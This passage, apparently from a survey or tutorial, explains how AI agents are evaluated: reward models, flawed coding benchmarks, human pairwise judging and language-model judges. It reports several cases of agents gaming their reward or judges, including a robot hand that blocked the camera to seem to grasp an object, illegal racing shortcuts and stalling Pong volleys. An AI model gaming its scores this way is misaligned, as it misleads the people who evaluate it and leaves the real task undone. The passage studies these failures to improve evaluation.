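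The result depends on having enough comparisons from a wide enough range of behaviour. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but a racing game required many more comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write reward functions and a model that can interpret video to compare the trained agents. They tested whether a higher coefficient predicted which of two reward functions would produce the preferred agent. The predictions were comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Their main experiments had collected at most 40, so they concluded that the coefficient had probably not helped much.

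Disagreement between people also limits how high the coefficient can be. When Ma and colleagues asked ten people familiar with the game to compare pairs of agents, the ten agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. In the study's version of the formula, this corresponds to a coefficient of 2 × 0.785 − 1 = 0.57. A reward function that matched one of these people perfectly would therefore match the others only moderately well.

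A high coefficient is weaker evidence if someone chose the reward function to maximise it. The 2026 study also trained reward models directly on a smooth version of the coefficient. On three tasks, these models matched or outperformed models trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. To check such a model, an experimenter needs comparisons that were not used to train it.

### Known scores that differ from what people want

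An experimenter can know a reward function exactly and still score agents by the wrong thing. In one task from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, an agent controls several cars where an on-ramp joins a highway, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent learns to block the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic moving fast but stops other cars from joining it. A reward based on average commuting time penalises this.

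Ma and colleagues had to turn a goal stated in words, winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, into a score. They used the agent's finishing position but placed it last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the track. They added the off-track rule after some agents gained an advantage through illegal shortcuts. The score represents sportsmanship only as well as contact time and off-track time do.

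Automatic tests of code are a widely used example of a known score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems, each based on a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the code, and writes a change. A program runs two sets of tests that the agent cannot see. One set checks that the change solves the problem, and the other checks that existing features still work. The agent passes only if its change passes every test, so its reward is in effect 1 or 0 at the end of each problem.

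OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier set, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them (about 82).

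In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

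The audited problems were unusually difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If agents could pass these only through luck or inside knowledge, the highest score without either would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the description for some problems, which means they had been trained on those problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore come from more exposure to the answers rather than greater skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

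OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company has since audited SWE-bench Pro in a similar way.

The audit found that the tests reject some good code. The tests also accept code that a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to include, would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests directly with human review by asking maintainers to review changes written by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study covered 296 changes, four maintainers and three projects.

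The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. According to a summary of the study on the developer news site daily.dev, their approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate in the automatic tests. Their reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the main problem. The maintainers also reviewed changes written by people, which allowed the researchers to adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

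The tests therefore give too few points to agents that write sound code in an unexpected way and too many to agents that write untidy code that passes. No single correction to the score would fix both errors. Depending on how often each occurs, the tests could rank two agents in the opposite order from the maintainers.

METR's result means that an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark might not produce acceptable solutions to 60% of a project's real problems. METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on what AI agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human developer, had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer's comments.

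## Evaluating an agent against a goal stated in words

The maintainers in METR's study could tell good code from bad without a formula, and the owner of a dirty table can likewise tell whether it has been cleaned well. Christiano and colleagues rely on such judgements for tasks without a reward function. A person judges the agent's behaviour against a goal stated in natural language, and the researchers publish videos of the agent's attempts.

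### The new behaviours of 2017

The researchers trained agents to do three things that the standard tasks do not reward. They used the same settings as in their tests with hidden reward functions.

| Goal | Human comparisons | Result, as the researchers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| The one-legged Hopper robot does a series of backflips | 900, in under an hour | It consistently flips, lands upright and repeats |
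| The two-legged Half-Cheetah robot moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | It moves forward while standing on one leg |
| The car in Enduro keeps level with other cars | About 1,300, over 4 million frames of play | It stays almost exactly level for a substantial part of the episode, but changes of background confuse it |

An agent that keeps level with other cars would do badly under Enduro's own reward for overtaking.

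These results show that about an hour of comparisons can be enough to teach an agent an unusual behavior, but they are weak as an evaluation. The researchers both gave the training comparisons and described the outcome, and they may have judged the backflips generously after spending an hour teaching them. They did not count successful backflips, ask anyone outside the team to judge, or report a comparison with agents trained another way.

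A blog post about the work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds an informal comparison. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The agent trained on it could also flip, but they found it much less elegant. Their formula for the reward at each step was

b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1w + 0.05s),

where b is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, w measures the effort at its joints, and s is its backward speed. The formula needs only the current observation and action, so it is a reward function in the sense of the 2017 definition. An experimenter could score both agents with it, but it rewards fast spinning and has no term for landing upright. The agent trained on the formula would probably earn the higher total, although the researchers preferred the other agent's flips.

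### Scoring an agent by the reward it learned from

The sum of the reward model r̂'s predictions is an unreliable substitute for a judge, because the agent learned to maximise those predictions, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose r̂ has the right values for a wipe, an idle step and a broken cup, but also gives 2 for waving the cloth in front of the camera because it cannot distinguish this from a wipe. An untrained robot hardly ever waves the cloth, so r̂ predicts the owner's answer to almost every comparison. But waving is easier than wiping and can continue when no dirty patches are left, so the trained robot may do nothing else. Over an evening of ten steps, it would then collect 20 from r̂, as much as a robot that wipes ten patches, though the owner would immediately notice that the table is as dirty as before.

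Christiano and colleagues report that some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which could lead to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A synthetic oracle answered the comparisons, so human error did not cause this behavior. If feedback continues during training, a judge who sees the volleys can prefer clips in which the agent wins a point.

High accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee a useful reward model either. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to build agents for the video game Minecraft. One team's reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of their final entry. The team had been short of time and had generated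 the preferences with simple rules, such as always preferring a clip of a person to a clip of an agent, which a model can learn to follow by recognising human play without learning what the task is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90% of these labels. As they optimised language models against the proxies, the proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

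One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far this moves the model from its starting point, the researchers used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

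where α and β depend on the proxy. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero when d = α/β. If, for example, α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The researchers settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, their second method, they found R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

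Random errors in the proxy explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that is 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold score on average, but by half as much. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being larger for unusual answers.

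Gao and colleagues used models that are now old, but later studies have found the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices in place of a gold score, and the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

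Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the experimenter allows. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Extra data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

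In all three studies the final judgments came from a model, so we cannot tell from them how steep the fall would be if people were judging. The studies do show that an experimenter cannot use the total reward under r̂ to decide when to stop, because it can keep rising after the behaviour has begun to get worse.

### What a sentence covers and what it leaves open

A person who judges whether a robot has followed the instruction "Clean the table" uses a great deal of knowledge that the instruction does not mention. She will object if the robot sweeps the dirt onto the floor, even if she had never thought of that before. She can also judge a whole evening without having to add up scores for separate steps, and give the robot credit for mopping up after an accident. A reward function would need to assign the right number to each of these cases in advance, and nobody has yet written one that does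 this for ordinary household goals.

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 provide good examples of goals stated in words. Teams had to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape and build things from blocks. The agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, pen up animals and build a house. The organisers gave a written description of each task but no reward function. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reprints the 2022 instructions.

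Some of the words in the goals are vague. The agent has to build "a beautiful waterfall" and then position itself to take a scenic picture of it, but two judges can watch the same video carefully and disagree about whether the waterfall is beautiful. The house has to be in the style of the village, and the organisers added that they were more interested in slight deviations than in an exact copy. A judge who had read only the main sentence of the goal might have ranked an exact copy highest.

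Other conditions are easy to forget until someone breaks them. The organisers had to specify that an agent looking for a cave may not dig down from the surface. They also told agents not to harm the village, for example by attacking villagers, damaging houses or farms, or taking animals from existing pens. The judge still had to decide whether other actions, such as cutting down the village's trees, counted as harm.

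The result also depends on who interprets the sentence. In the 2017 paper, the goal for Enduro is to keep alongside other cars. The researchers instructed judges to prefer driving in which the agent neither passes other cars nor is passed by them, and told them that having no cars around is also fine. An agent on an empty road satisfies these instructions without keeping alongside anything. The researchers presumably knew what they meant, but a hired judge has only the instructions, and the person who will use the agent may be neither a researcher nor a judge.

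### Numbers without a reward function

Judging an agent against a goal stated in words can still produce a number. If a judge watches 50 evenings and finds the table clean after 40 of them, the robot's success rate is 80%. She could also rate each evening from 0 to 100 and take the average, or compare robots in pairs and rank them. None of these methods requires her to know how much a wipe is worth. The evaluations are numerical, but they are not based on reward as the 2017 definition uses the term.

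Suppose judges watch videos of three robots, two at a time, and decide which of the two better fulfils the goal "clean the table without breaking anything". They compare each pair 20 times.

| Pair | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful against hasty | 15 to 5 | 3 to 1 |
| Hasty against idle | 15 to 5 | 3 to 1 |
| Careful against idle | 18 to 2 | 9 to 1 |

The Bradley-Terry model works for robots as well as for clips, with one score for each robot instead of a reward for each step. The difference between two robots' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first is preferred to the second. If the idle robot has a score of 0, the hasty robot has log 3, or 1.10, and the careful robot has 2.20. The difference between careful and idle is log 9, which matches the third row. Real results rarely fit this well, and no set of scores can reproduce the results if majorities prefer careful to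 hasty, hasty to idle, and idle to careful.

These scores have no meaning outside the group of robots. The BASALT organisers put scores on a common scale by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. This gives the careful robot 1.10. Now suppose a person joins the group and beats the careful robot in 81 of every 82 comparisons, which gives the person a score of 6.59 before rescaling. The careful robot's score on the common scale drops to −0.11, although it cleans exactly as before.

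BASALT used this kind of evaluation on a large scale. The organisers ran every agent in the same test worlds and showed judges pairs of videos. They calculated scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that also estimates how uncertain each rating is. In 2021 the three best teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth had 0.05. Shah and colleagues had collected thousands of comparisons, but say a second evaluation might well have ranked the top three differently. Measuring small differences this way takes many comparisons, about 400 to distinguish an agent that wins 55% of the time from one that wins half the time.

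A ranking also doesn't show whether any agent achieved the goal. In 2021 the best cave-finding agents clearly outperformed the organisers' baseline, but they succeeded far less often than people do. In 2022 the organisers included two expert players and an agent that acted at random, which made the scores easier to interpret.

| Player | Average score, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Two expert players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
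| First-placed team | 0.73 |
| Second-placed team | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

The winning team was further behind the weaker expert than it was ahead of the second team, by 1.44 to 0.60.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended pairwise judgement to real robot arms. Evaluators at seven universities arranged their own scenes and wrote their own instructions for the robot. In each session, an evaluator ran two policies from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice in writing. Evaluators made 612 such comparisons of seven policies.

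To test the ranking, the evaluators also ran and scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The researchers ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these runs and used the result as a reference. The comparisons reproduced this reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allowed for differences between tasks did better than the plain one. However, the reference ranking favored the comparisons because it came from the same tasks and evaluators, while the conventional test used other tasks.

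The evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. The researchers had let them decide what made one policy better. A preference can therefore reflect qualities that are not part of the instruction or the progress score, and Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both preferences and progress scores.

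### Written criteria

An evaluator can also divide a goal into written criteria and judge each one separately. The judges in BASALT 2022 did this in addition to choosing the better player. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that they answered at least one question about what the players had achieved and made four to seven further comparisons, such as which player was more human-like. The 3,049 evaluations took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, whereas the contractors in 2017 needed only seconds to compare a pair of short clips.

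Criteria show why one agent did better than another, but to get a single score, someone has to choose the weights. Suppose a clean table is worth up to 5 points, unbroken cups 4, and hanging up the cloth 1. A robot that cleans the whole table, breaks a cup and hangs up the cloth gets 6. A robot that cleans half the table, breaks nothing and hangs up the cloth gets 7.5. If unbroken cups are worth only 2 points, the scores are 6 and 5.5, and the first robot scores higher. Choosing these weights is the same problem as choosing the penalty for a broken cup in a reward function, except that the points apply to a whole evening.

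Milani and colleagues suggest a few measures that a program can count to follow an agent's progress in training, such as the number of right mouse clicks, which mostly correspond to placing blocks. People building a house made around 180 of them. Although an agent that never places a block has certainly not built a house, one that places 180 may not have built anything either. Milani and colleagues therefore warn against using these counts as training targets, and recommend that people make the final evaluation.

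### The reliability of human judges

Some human judgements are careless. In 2022, the BASALT organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepted only workers with excellent records, and tested their knowledge of Minecraft. They still had to discard 417 of 3,466 answers, or 12%. They found many of these by reading the reasons judges had to write for each choice, some of which were irrelevant or copied.

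Other judgements contain little information because they are draws. Judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The 2022 figures were highest for penning animals and building a house. The agents had improved between the two years, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, so it is unclear which change lowered the share of draws.

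Experts with time to investigate can agree quite closely on a yes-or-no question. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 attempts by AI agents to do tasks on websites, such as finding a second-hand phone and making an offer for it. The experts decided whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. For one agent on one set of tasks, a second expert repeated the work, and the two agreed about success in 89.3% of cases. If 30% of attempts had succeeded, two people who each guessed "success" at random 30% of the time would agree by chance in 58% of cases. The experts agreed much more closely than that, and more closely than the ten people in the racing-game study by Ma and colleagues, who had a less definite question to answer.

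Agreement among judges doesn't help if they all see the same misleading evidence. In the 2017 blog post, OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Ten judges watching the video might all have agreed that the grasp succeeded. Each time a judge preferred such a clip, that preference trained the reward model to reward the appearance of a grasp. A reward function for looking like a grasp would generate those preferences perfectly, so the agent deserved a high score under the 2017 definition.

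The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In general, judges need information beyond the view in which the agent learned to look good. The RoboArena evaluators had the robot and the objects in front of them. Lù and colleagues' experts could open the website itself when the screenshots were not clear enough.

### Language models as judges

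People are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Lù and colleagues compared 12 such judges, and the web benchmarks' official rules for deciding success, with their experts. Precision is the share of a judge's "successes" that the experts also called successes. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that the judge also called successes. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the successes a judge reports to the successes the experts found.

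| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, reading the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge built on Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

GPT-4o had the highest precision of the language models, but about three in ten of the attempts it judged successful were failures. The official rules missed 44% of the real successes, often because an agent can complete a task in a way the rule writer did not expect.

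A single agreement figure would hide this difference. For every 100 real successes, GPT-4o missed 17 and wrongly accepted 36 failures, for a total of 53 errors. The rules missed 44 and wrongly accepted 11, for a total of 55. If 30% of all attempts had succeeded, both would have agreed with the experts in about 84% of cases, while a judge that called every attempt a failure would have agreed in 70%. These figures are a reason for caution about reports that a model agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as Zheng and others found in 2023 for GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers.

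No judge was best on every benchmark. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on basic office tasks but 63.0% on tasks that required looking at images. If one agent is tested mostly on office tasks and another mostly on image tasks, the judge will overrate the second agent more.

The judges were much worse at detecting harm. Lù and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-4o mini with four versions of the input. It detected between 32% and 76% of the attempts with possible side effects, but about 93% of its warnings were false alarms. Conditions such as "don't harm the village" therefore seem particularly hard for a model of this kind to judge. The models in the study were leading or widely used in early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well current models judge.

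More recent work tries to correct the tendency to accept failures. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents RubricForge, a method that learns written criteria for judging agents. With these criteria, a model could grade an attempt using only the record of the agent's actions when running a benchmark's own check again is too expensive or unsafe. RubricForge learns the criteria from the results of those checks. One such check, for customer-service agents, compares the final state of a database with the correct state. The standard is therefore agreement with a program's verdict rather than with experts' judgment. If a check rejects valid solutions, as the official rules in Lù and colleagues' study often did, criteria learned from it may reject them too.

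Lù and colleagues also suggest using language-model judges to supply rewards during training. The judge would then be in the same position as r̂. The agent would learn to do whatever the judge accepts, including failures it wrongly marks as successes, so evaluating the agent would require a different judge.
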